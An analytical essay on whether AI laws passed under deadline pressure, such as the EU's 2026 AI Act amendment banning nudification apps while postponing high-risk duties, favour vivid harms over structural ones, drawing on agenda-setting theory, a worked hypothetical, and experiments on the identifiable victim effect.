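# Do AI rules made against a deadline favour vivid harms over structural ones?

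## Vivid harms, structural harms and deadlines: what the claim says

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a general law on AI. Much of it concerns high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, or as a safety part of a regulated product. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an amendment to the Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. From 2 December 2026, the amendment bans nudification apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. It also postpones the duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*.

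Critics objected to pairing the ban with delayed safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, titled after the amendment's nickname, warned that a "headline ban should not distract from the wider reality" of those delays. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the joint paper of nine rights organisations behind that warning, complained that legislators had rushed the ban in through the wrong procedure. Similarly, *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports in US states, found that the reports framed harms as individual rather than systemic. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policy overlooks addiction to AI and the slow loss of skills among people who rely on it.

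The claim is that lawmakers who work against a deadline favour harms that are easy to picture, such as sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of a person), and leave biased decisions, lost jobs and concentrated power for later. Some critics who make this claim are complaining about a distracted public, others about a hurried procedure, and others about the way harms are habitually framed.

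### Telling the two kinds of harm apart

A vivid harm has an identifiable victim, a definite moment and usually a visible culprit, so a journalist or legislator can tell a single case as a story. A structural harm builds up across many people or institutions, with no single moment or culprit. An observer can tell the two apart by asking four questions, none of which requires judging how bad the harm is. Can anyone name a victim? Does the harm have a date? Did a particular person or company do it? Is there immediate evidence, such as an image or a recording, or must everyone wait for statistics?

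A fake nude image of a pupil passes most of these checks, while hiring software that ranks applicants from one group slightly lower fails nearly all of them. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, and the bias appears only when somebody compares thousands of applications. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, describes harms of this sort as emergent and delayed. Discrimination can arise from the interaction of a model, an institution's data practices and its users' behaviour, even where each looks harmless alone.

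Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for a structural view of AI risk because the usual division into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step in a causal chain. Misuse is unethical use, such as making deepfakes for political disruption. An accident is unintended behaviour by the system, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They argued that technology can also do damage earlier in the chain, by changing people's incentives. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but on one prominent but disputed interpretation, the system forced states into speedy, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

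Their test for a structural risk is to imagine that one agent had behaved differently, such as a malicious user with better motives or an engineer who took more care. If the risk would then fall significantly, it is a case of misuse or accident. If it would stay about the same, the cause is structural, and, as with an avalanche, it is more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. They say AI could create monopolistic markets, replace workers and erode privacy without any accident or obvious misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) that "structural" suggests to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

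This typology does not line up exactly with the four checks, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks by their causes and the checks sort harms by how they appear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention algorithmic bias as an accidental fault that a single company can work on, but a biased hiring system counts as structural on the checks because its effects are spread thinly over many people. Uber's fatal self-driving crash in early 2018, which they also describe, was a vivid harm with largely structural causes. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

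So a vivid event does not determine what the resulting rule will cover. After such a crash, a legislature could regulate brakes or the conditions under which companies test cars on public roads. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on the typology, accepts that structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents, and notes that a category built on "especially important" structural causes would have vague boundaries.

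### Borderline cases

| Harm | Named victim | Definite moment | Visible culprit | Evidence at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude image of a pupil | Yes | Yes | Often unknown | Usually |
| Hiring software biased against a group | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Teenager's suicide after chatbot use | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Chat logs, but the cause is contested |
| Cyberattack that relied on AI | Often an organisation | Yes, though sometimes found late | Usually hidden | Partly |
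| Electricity bills raised by data centres | Whole regions | No, though the bill has a date | No | The bill, but not its cause |

Like the Uber crash, the suicide is reported as one family's loss, but its causes may include design choices and commercial pressures common to a whole industry. A law requiring a crisis-line notice addresses the vivid harm, while a law limiting designs that keep users talking addresses the structural part.

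A cyberattack is a vivid event, but the conditions behind it may be structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders and so push states to break into one another's networks first.

Of the three examples, the electricity bill best shows that vividness differs from salience, the attention an issue has at a given time from the public, the press or lawmakers. Each household can see its total, but working out how much of the rise comes from data centres, and how much from fuel prices or ageing power lines, requires detailed accounting. By the checks this is a structural harm, yet it can still make voters angry. Calling a harm vivid because it got attention makes the claim true by definition, so the checks have to be applied before anyone looks at which harms led to laws.

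Whether a culprit can be identified may matter less than it seems. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from press reports. In 9.4% of them, nobody knew who had developed the AI system or who had used it, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. These cases seemed to stimulate the greatest demand for legislation. They made up 29% of the 48 incidents with a recorded response, about three times their share of the database. That is only about fourteen incidents, and the researchers stress the database's sampling bias, so the finding is tentative.

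Their main example is still striking. In 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nudes of female students had circulated among pupils. The police recovered no images, which made it hard to trace who was responsible, and calls for a new law followed anyway. But somebody did make those pictures, whereas there may be nobody responsible when a whole occupation shrinks over ten years.

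Vivid harms can also be serious. AlgorithmWatch objected to the way the EU ban came about but called the harms it addresses "real and severe", and a nudification app can repeat the same abuse on a very large number of people. A legislature may be right to deal with such harms first.

A harm can be vivid without being near at hand. A story in which an AI system seizes control of a country's power grid has a culprit and a dramatic moment, although it has no victims yet and no evidence. Catastrophes can also have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might help one state track another's missile submarines, which would tempt even a defensively minded government to escalate first in a crisis. A resulting nuclear war might involve no AI system at all. Long-term catastrophic risk can therefore be vivid or structural, depending on which scenario people have in mind.

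### Four sources of time pressure

A deadline is a date after which acting becomes impossible, pointless or harder. Lawmakers also hurry when there is no deadline, usually because of a scandal. Attention fades, and a proposal that waits may lose support. A scandal also influences which topic lawmakers hurry to address. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traced the ban to global outrage over non-consensual nudes generated by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

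An election sets a fixed deadline that favours certain topics. A fake recording of a candidate does its damage before the vote, so a rule that arrives afterwards is too late for that election. The end of a legislative session or a negotiation also sets a deadline, but without favouring any topic. Bills on unrelated matters compete for the same last hours, and unfinished ones lapse or wait. The nearest equivalent in the EU is the final round of a trilogue, the closed negotiation in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree the text of a law.

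The last source of deadlines is the date on which an existing law starts to apply. The high-risk duties in the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment's recitals, which state the reasons for it, cite the Act's "imminent general application" as grounds for urgency (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to begin (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

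These deadlines put pressure on different people because missing them has different consequences. If a session ends without agreement, there is no new rule. If the EU's legislators had missed 2 August, the stricter duties would have taken effect, so that deadline put the most pressure on people who wanted a delay. A general claim that deadlines hurt structural rules has to hold in both cases.

### One claim, three questions

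The claim that lawmakers in a hurry choose vivid harms more often needs a baseline, and slower laws are a better one than counts of real incidents. Richards and colleagues warn that harms nobody has yet articulated well are likely to be missing from their incident database. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, give a similar warning about the 1,060 incidents they studied, of which 7% led to legal or policy reform. If both the press and the legislature lean towards vivid harms, laws that match the incident record will look balanced when they are not. If hurried laws contain structural provisions about as often as slower ones, the claim fails at this step.

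Some slow harms have also led to legislation. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, observe that high-profile incidents of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance had already shifted policy, citing the pushback against a British visa-sorting algorithm and the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, a US law on AI in job interviews. The AI Act's high-risk duties are also largely about bias and opacity. These cases are evidence against the idea that structural harms never shape the rules, but weaker evidence against the idea that vividness helps, since some of those harms were addressed because an incident had made them visible.

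A second question is whether structural rules lose anything as a result. They can be dropped from a bill, narrowed or postponed. Even a postponement may permanently exempt some systems. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, points out that the Act is not retroactive, so systems already on the market could stay outside it. When one issue or rule takes the time, attention or support that another would have had, this is usually called displacement. Stix and Maas raise this possibility when they warn against rival camps in AI policy treating public attention as a zero-sum good while the window for shaping policy closes. Their warning is about strategy and is not based on measurement.

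Displacement means that the structural rule would have done better without the vivid one. Evidence that the structural rule was already in trouble counts against this, as does evidence that a popular ban helped other provisions pass. The EU amendment fits poorly with the simple version of the claim. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's summary published in November, already lists a delay of up to 16 months. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a notice of March 2026, announced months later that members wanted to add the ban, so the ban cannot have prompted the delay. It may have made the delay easier to vote for, but that is much harder to test.

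If hurried laws do favour vivid harms, the cause could be the deadline or the shocking event that came before it. The European case of 2026 had both, so separating them takes cases with only one. If lawmakers with plenty of time after a scandal still write narrow rules about that scandal, the deadline has little effect. If laws rushed through at the end of a session lean towards vivid harms when no scandal has occurred, the event cannot be the whole explanation. The finding in *Regulating AI* already gives some reason to doubt that deadlines are the cause, since the individual framing turned up there too, and a policy report is written more slowly than a bill in its last night of talks.

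A third possible explanation is the remedy. A ban on an app with one purpose can take effect within months, while duties on high-risk systems depend on technical standards and national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), explains that the lateness of both is the official reason for the European delay. If vivid harms tend to have short remedies, a deadline could favour them for that reason alone. Short structural rules, such as a duty to tell job applicants that software has screened them, would test this. If hurried legislatures pass those as readily as bans on deepfakes, vividness explains little of the preference.

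## Theories of how issues reach the political agenda

Governments have far more problems than they can deal with, and political scientists have several theories about which ones officials take up. The theories differ on what happens to a slow, undramatic problem when a dramatic one arrives. Under some, the slow problem loses its place, but under another it may even benefit if somebody has a proposal ready. The theories were not written about AI, so applying them to AI rules takes some inference.

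Reaching the agenda is only one step towards a law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of this literature, treats adoption as a separate success, which comes when a government chooses one of several competing ideas and formally makes it policy. For example, biased hiring software reached the European agenda years ago, but the duties meant to deal with it still do not apply.

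### Why attention rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that American interest in domestic problems follows a five-stage cycle that has little to do with how bad the problems are. In the first stage, a few experts worry about a problem but the public does not, although conditions are usually worse than they will be when people notice. In the second, often after dramatic events such as the city riots of 1965 to 1967, the public becomes alarmed, but is confident that the government can fix the problem soon without changing how society works. In the third, people learn what a real solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them, as smog comes from cars. In the fourth, people get discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and by then some other problem has usually reached its second stage.

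In the fifth stage, the problem attracts only occasional bursts of interest. It still has an advantage over problems that never drew wide attention, because the agencies and programmes that governments set up when interest was highest tend to survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty in the 1960s, was still running when Downs wrote, though with much less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively.

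Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurts a minority (usually under 15% of the population), results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and is not exciting, or no longer is. Biased hiring software fits quite well, because the applicants who lose out are a minority, employers save time, and there is nothing to show on television. Electricity bills raised by data centres fit less well because whole regions pay them, so there is some reason to expect public anger about them to last.

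On this account, lawmakers who write a rule at the height of alarm would choose remedies that seem quick and require little of most voters. A ban on nudification apps is a good example. Hardly anyone has to give anything up for it, so it is barely affected by the later stage, when people realise what a remedy requires of them. Duties on hiring systems are more vulnerable then, because many ordinary companies would have to meet them. But the cycle also gives supporters of structural rules a reason to hurry. If support fades once people see what the rules require, the best chance to pass them may come while the public is still alarmed, and an agency set up in haste may keep working for years.

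Some evidence supports Downs's claim about institutions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, compared public concern about various issues with the US government's creation and replacement of organisations. Activity in a policy area usually peaked during or immediately after the peak in public concern, and officials later replaced the new organisations more often than they left them alone. The timing fits Downs's account, but it does not show whether the organisations did anything about the causes of the problem.

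### Events and cascades

Downs is vague about what starts the alarm, and later work on focusing events fills much of that gap. The political scientist John Kingdon, who introduced the term, applied it loosely to crises and disasters, but also to powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland proposed a narrower definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or points to worse harm to come, the harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. The last condition matters because officials and industries often know about a problem long before the public does, which gives them time to prepare their account of it. Birkland (2018) still considered Kingdon's version too broad.

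The criteria for a focusing event are close to the checks for a vivid harm, except that a focusing event, such as a hurricane, needs no culprit. The fake nudes at the high school in Westfield would probably qualify, but thousands of slightly lower rankings by hiring software would not, unless a leak or an audit made them news on a single day.

People can draw different lessons from the same event, though. Birkland says events give advocates of particular policies better arguments, but he is wary of the appealing idea that events make the "real" problem clear and so speed up the right policy. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 article, likewise describes how advocates use stories to capture what an event means and to argue for changes that would prevent another. A deepfake scandal can become a story about one nasty app or about companies that release image generators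 without adequate checks. So the event probably determines the topic of a hurried rule, while the rule's breadth depends on whose story prevails.

An event can also set off a process that leads people to believe far more than the facts support. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim about a danger, which makes examples easier to recall and makes the danger seem more plausible to the next person who hears of it. Some people join in because they have little information of their own and sensibly go by what others appear to believe. Others have doubts but keep quiet or pretend to agree to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call the activists, companies and officials who try to start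 cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and think many or most of them are sincere.

Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where the Hooker Chemical Company had put more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and frightening local news stories followed. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found low levels of carcinogens and reported that they were not threatening. But a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours, and the state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. In 1980 residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6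 billion. Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

If a cascade is behind a rushed AI rule, the rule should be hard to oppose and hard to repeal, because a doubter gains little by speaking up alone and younger people learn about the danger from the same stories. Kuran and Sunstein add that every such cascade comes with an "unavailability cascade", in which evidence against the danger becomes harder to find and riskier to mention. This affects evidence about one danger and does not by itself push other dangers aside. They argue that other dangers lose out when a government calms fears about a tiny risk with money taken from programmes that deal with bigger ones.

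The theory is an awkward fit for deepfakes. Kuran and Sunstein's examples were scares about risks they considered minor, whereas the abuse that nudification apps enable is real, so any error would be in how much weight it received. Cascades are also difficult to detect from the outside. The European Parliament's large majority for the 2026 amendment could reflect fear of opposing a popular ban, honest agreement, or bargaining over the rest of the package. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls in such cases, since people can then safely give unpopular answers.

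They do not think that cascades are always harmful. Such campaigns can overcome public apathy about long-neglected problems, and they suggest this might help with problems such as second-hand smoke and global warming, both of which are structural harms. They also note that a cascade can reduce concern about a serious danger.

### Limited room

The theory that most directly supports displacement comes from sociology. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "arenas" such as the press. Each arena has a finite carrying capacity, measurable in newspaper columns, minutes of airtime or hours of hearings. A problem needs sustained drama to keep its place, and success in one arena promotes success in others, since legislators follow the news and reporters follow legislators. Geels and Penna (2015),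 quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarise the outcome as a hierarchy in which a few problems become celebrities, more get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins.

If lawmakers have room for only one AI problem, then, a deepfake scandal should get their attention ahead of hiring bias. But their capacity is limited in quiet years too, so they should favour dramatic problems even without a deadline, and a deadline would only strengthen that preference. The theory also doesn't predict which problem will lose attention. A deepfake scandal might take time from a hospital bill, which would increase the total time lawmakers give to AI. They could then pass a structural AI rule along with a deepfake ban.

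Something similar happened with global warming. Scientists' warnings got little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988 made a slow problem dramatic. Attention to it then declined again.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones apply the idea of scarcity to government. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, is that policies stay much the same for long periods and then change abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes this pattern partly to the fact that governments, like people, have limited attention. While people regard a policy as technical and a little dull, a small group of specialists can run it quietly in one place. If somebody recasts it as a major public question, other committees, courts and political leaders take it up, and the old arrangement may collapse. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner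 and Jones argue that the institutions created in such a burst of change can last for decades, until a later burst destroys them.

The limit on attention is less uniform than Hilgartner and Bosk's model suggests, because specialist bodies can work on many issues in parallel while presidents, party leaders and full legislatures take up only a few at a time. A structural AI rule may therefore survive a scandal while specialists are drafting it, but become vulnerable when it needs a decision from the few people at the top, as on the final night of a trilogue. Because institutions persist, a narrow law written in a hurry may also shape a country's approach to AI for a long time.

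Issues may also reach the agenda through routes other than the legislature. In *Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner and Jones point to the American settlement with the tobacco companies, which resulted mostly from new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied. Smoking counts as a structural harm under the checks because no single death has a clear date or culprit, and the states got their remedy through litigation.

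### Proposals that wait for their moment

Kingdon's theory is the hardest to reconcile with displacement. He set it out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviews with more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mostly in health and transport. He described three "streams" of activity that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and changes of government. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Current Trends in Multiple Streams Research*, describe a policy window as an often brief chance to bring the three streams together.

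Attention shifts quickly, but solutions take a long time to produce. Specialists may spend years "softening" an idea until it is workable and enough people will accept it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them. Cairney (2017) concludes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that by the time attention lurches to a problem, it is too late to start producing a solution. Successful advocates instead "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*).

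On this view, a structural rule can pass in a hurry if its text is ready. Love Canal is a good example, though Kuran and Sunstein discuss it for a different purpose. The EPA had been drafting an ambitious law on abandoned waste before the heavy news coverage of 1978. The publicity was crucial to the law's passage, but because officials had already done much of the work, the law covered dumps across the country, most of which had never been on television.

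Cases that fit the theory are easy to find in hindsight, since any proposal that passed will look as if it had been ready. A fair test would record which proposals were ready before the window opened and count the ones that failed anyway. Cairney complains that most scholars apply the theory superficially, and that the flexibility that makes it popular is also its weakness.

How a policy window opens also affects which proposals do well. After a scandal, officials look for a solution to the problem in the news, whereas a new government often looks for problems to which it can attach policies it already likes. A finished rule on hiring bias would not address fake nudes, so it would probably do better after an election than after a deepfake scandal. A finished rule that made the developers of image generators responsible for foreseeable abuse might do well after either. Some windows open on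 a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal. These suit structural proposals because, unlike the date of a scandal, the date is known years ahead, so supporters can prepare.

Kingdon differs from Hilgartner and Bosk mainly over which resource runs out first. If it is attention, as Hilgartner and Bosk argue, a finished draft helps little because decision-makers do not read it. If it is the labour of drafting and negotiating, as in Kingdon's account, advocates can do much of that work in advance. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties in the EU AI Act even though they were already law. This can still fit Kingdon's account, because the standards and authorities were running late and the legal text was only part of the solution.

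### A worked example

A hypothetical example, not taken from these theorists, shows how time and salience can have different effects. Suppose lawmakers have T hours and three possible provisions. A structural rule is worth 10 points to them and takes 30 hours to finish. A ban on a type of app is worth 6 points and takes 5 hours. A labelling rule for AI-generated images is worth 3 points and also takes 5 hours. The lawmakers pick the set of provisions worth the most points that they can finish in T hours.

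| Hours available | Hours the structural rule needs | Worth of the ban | What passes | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 6 | All three | 19 |
| 12 | 30 | 6 | Ban and label | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | Structural rule and ban | 16 |
| 34 | 30 | 6 | Structural rule | 10 |
| 34 | 30 | 8 | Ban and label | 11 |

Lawmakers can pass every rule in 40 hours, but in 12 they don't have time for the structural rule, however much they value it. The ban and the label still pass because they are short, regardless of how vivid the harms they address are.

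The third row is Kingdon's case. Someone has already drafted the structural rule, which leaves only 6 hours of work, so it passes alongside the ban within the same 12 hours. Whether a rule is labelled vivid or structural makes no difference here. Officials, campaigners or lobbyists did the other 24 hours of work earlier, and groups that can afford to keep drafts ready will benefit most, whether or not their proposals are good.

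With 34 hours, the structural rule takes up nearly all the time. Lawmakers choose it because it is worth 10, while the ban and the label together are worth only 9. Then a scandal raises the worth of the ban from 6 to 8, while the time available stays the same. The ban and the label are now worth 11 together, so lawmakers choose them instead.

Removing the ban from the example tests for displacement. In the 12-hour case, the structural rule still fails, so the ban displaced nothing. In the 34-hour case after the scandal, the structural rule passes, worth 10 against 3 for the label, so the ban had displaced it. The original outcomes look the same in the statute book, because in both cases a ban and a labelling rule passed and a structural rule did not.

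The scandal also matters only when lawmakers have at least 30 hours but fewer than 35. With less time they cannot pass the structural rule anyway, and with 35 hours or more they can pass both it and the ban. Salience therefore affects only the choice among provisions that the time limit allows. A scandal can also change the time limit. If it persuades the leadership to find one more hour, making 35, both provisions pass. And if advocates convince lawmakers that the scandal is a symptom of the wider problem, they may raise the value of the structural rule from 10 to 12, which is enough for it to win at 34 hours.

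The example is simplified. Real legislatures have many members who value things differently, committees can work in parallel, and opponents of a provision can use up hours on purpose. Lawmakers also do not usually know T in advance. The example further assumes that a scandal raises the worth of the ban without lowering the worth of anything else. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether individuals have a fixed stock of worry, so that concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

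### Demands for proof

Even without a scandal or a deadline, lawmakers could favour visible harms because of the standard of evidence they apply. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments will systematically neglect certain risks if they hold AI regulation to too high a standard of proof. Some effects are hard to measure. For example, it is relatively easy to train a language model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias remains in how it describes different groups of people. Other harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings. The existing evidence also depends heavily on AI companies, which decide what to disclose and fund much of the research.

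Opponents of AI rules have demanded proof of very different kinds of harm. In 2024 several members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the most capable AI models, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, made a similar argument about discrimination, calling action on it a solution in search of a problem. A mass-casualty attack would be vivid but had not happened, while discrimination is a structural harm. Fake nudes easily meet a demand for proof, because the image itself is the evidence. So a high standard of proof favours harms that people have already seen, and these only partly overlap with vivid harms.

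If the standard of proof is the obstacle, the structural rule fails even when lawmakers have 40 hours, because they reject it before deciding how to spend their time. The deadline explanation instead predicts that a legislature with plenty of time will get round to the structural rule. Waiting may eventually help as evidence accumulates, but the companies that sell and use hiring software hold most of the records that would show bias, and they have little reason to publish them.

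Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering the most capable models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their assessment, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of the 15, and Britain and the United States met one each.

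They consider two objections. The first is that such rules burden developers. They reply that the biggest companies have already promised to do many of these things voluntarily, though this reply is more convincing for OpenAI than for a small firm selling software that ranks job applicants. The second is that process rules lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence should influence policy in this way.

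Their comparison with the tobacco industry, which called for more research in order to delay regulation, shows that a demand for proof can be a tactic, but not that it always is. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the article they criticise most, asks for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". They also accept caution about substantive rules, so the two sides are closer than the argument makes them look.

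The EU's 2026 amendment does not fit this distinction neatly. The nudification ban is a substantive rule supported by plenty of evidence. Most of the high-risk duties, such as documentation and risk management, are process rules, and by Casper and colleagues' reasoning a shortage of evidence would be a weak reason to delay them. Officially, the EU delayed them because the standards were late, which is closer to Kingdon's theory than to theirs.

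## Experiments on vividness, worry and support for policy

Some of these theories depend on how individuals react to danger. An availability cascade is unlikely to start unless people give examples more weight than statistics, and a new scare would draw little public support away from older issues unless people have a limited capacity for worry. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, though mostly on ordinary citizens and mostly with topics other than AI.

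### Dread

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from nuclear power to bicycles, on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly each one seemed. Two dimensions, dread and unknown risk, accounted for most of the differences. Hazards high on dread seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair in whom they hurt, while those high on unknown risk were new, hard to observe and slow to do damage. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, but unknown risk mattered much less.

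By that scheme, biased hiring software has most features of an unknown risk but few of a dreaded one, which would put it at a disadvantage with the public. But people can dread a hazard that has no named victim. In *Credible Threat*, a survey of attitudes to coronavirus and climate change, respondents saw the two risks as similar in many ways, although climate change is a structural harm. The more threatening they found either risk, the more they supported government spending on research to reduce it, even after the researchers controlled for political views. This is only a correlation, and people who already favour such spending may call the risk threatening for that reason.

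### One victim or many

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that people will pay far more to save one particular person than to prevent deaths among people nobody can yet name. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. It is the closest laboratory counterpart to a preference for vivid harms, but it is hard to isolate because a named victim usually comes with a face and a story, and people may be responding to those instead.

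Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, gave people almost no information about the victims they could help. Participants who had kept some money could share it with "victims" who had lost theirs and were known only by a number. They gave more if the number had already been drawn than if it was about to be drawn. Donors to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, also gave more when they read that a family "has been selected" than when they read that one "will be selected", though they weren't told which family.

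A more famous experiment tested the effect with a real charity appeal. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Half of the participants first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Without the lesson, people who saw a picture and short description of one girl gave $2.83 on average, and people who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17. The lesson reduced the average gift to the girl to $1.36 but barely changed the average gift in response to the statistics, which was $1.26.

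If lawmakers behaved like these donors, more time to think would reduce their support for a rule on a vivid harm but not increase their support for a rule on a structural harm. So the experiment gives some reason to expect that hurry favours rules on vivid harms, but little reason to expect that rules on structural harms would gain support if lawmakers had more time.

The finding has not held up well. In the original experiment, the girl's appeal didn't only identify a victim. It also had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help, and was only about a child. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) reports a version with 1,085 Americans in which the wording differed only in the victims, who were either a girl called Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya". It found no significant difference in feelings, donations or support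 for policy. The paper's other experiment, with 924 participants, compared one poor mother with a group of five, with statistics about millions, and with statistics plus one mother. Again, the number of victims made no significant difference.

FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Save the Children experiment, by Maier and colleagues, and records it as a failure. Identification explained about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original and essentially none in the replication, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Researchers who repeated another well-known experiment with 1,835 Americans also failed to find its original result, that people give most to a single identified child and less to a group of eight.

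Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis, pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and how much people help. This effect is real but tiny, accounting for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. It was reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need, or asked for money. Maier and colleagues reanalysed these studies, found signs that positive results had been more likely to be published, and estimated an average correlation of 0.002 after correcting for this.

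However, *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis with 13,259 participants, found that people helped less when there were more victims. Identifying victims seems to change feelings more dependably than behaviour. In the four studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, it had the intended emotional effects but did not reliably raise donations.

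Support for policy matters more than donations for the claim about AI rules. In earlier experiments on policy, unlike those on donations, stories about individuals won less support than broader accounts. Hart and colleagues describe work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that Americans supported welfare policies more after learning about poverty in the country as a whole than after a story about one poor person. Hart found more support for climate policies among people who had read about many polar bears at risk than among those who had read about one. One possible reason is that a story about an individual leads people to ask what that individual did wrong. This would matter less for a pupil in a fake nude image, whom few people would blame, than for a man who lost his job to software.

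The later experiments found no difference in either direction, so the best estimate is that a single case has little effect on policy support by itself. Hart and colleagues caution that their samples were too small to detect an effect as weak as 0.05. The victims' country had a much larger effect, and participants were considerably more willing to support aid to Americans than to Kenyans.

A visible culprit may affect people more strongly than a named victim. Small and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished the identified one more because of that anger. This fits poorly with the Westfield case, where people called for a law without waiting for a culprit to be identified. A wish to punish one person also gives a legislature no guidance on what to require of the companies whose tools that person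 used.

### Stories and statistics

Campaigners for AI rules usually have to choose between telling a story and giving numbers. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combines the results of 61 papers on which persuades people more. Stories did better when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics did better when engagement was low, for example because a threat was mild or affected other people.

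A teenager's suicide after using a chatbot involves a severe threat to health, so a story about one should persuade people well. For a legislator who will never apply for a job through it, biased hiring software affects other people, and the harm is not to health. If the pattern carries over, advocates of hiring rules would do better with figures than with a story about one rejected applicant, so the lack of a good story may hurt them less than critics suppose. But the companies hold those figures, and getting them is difficult.

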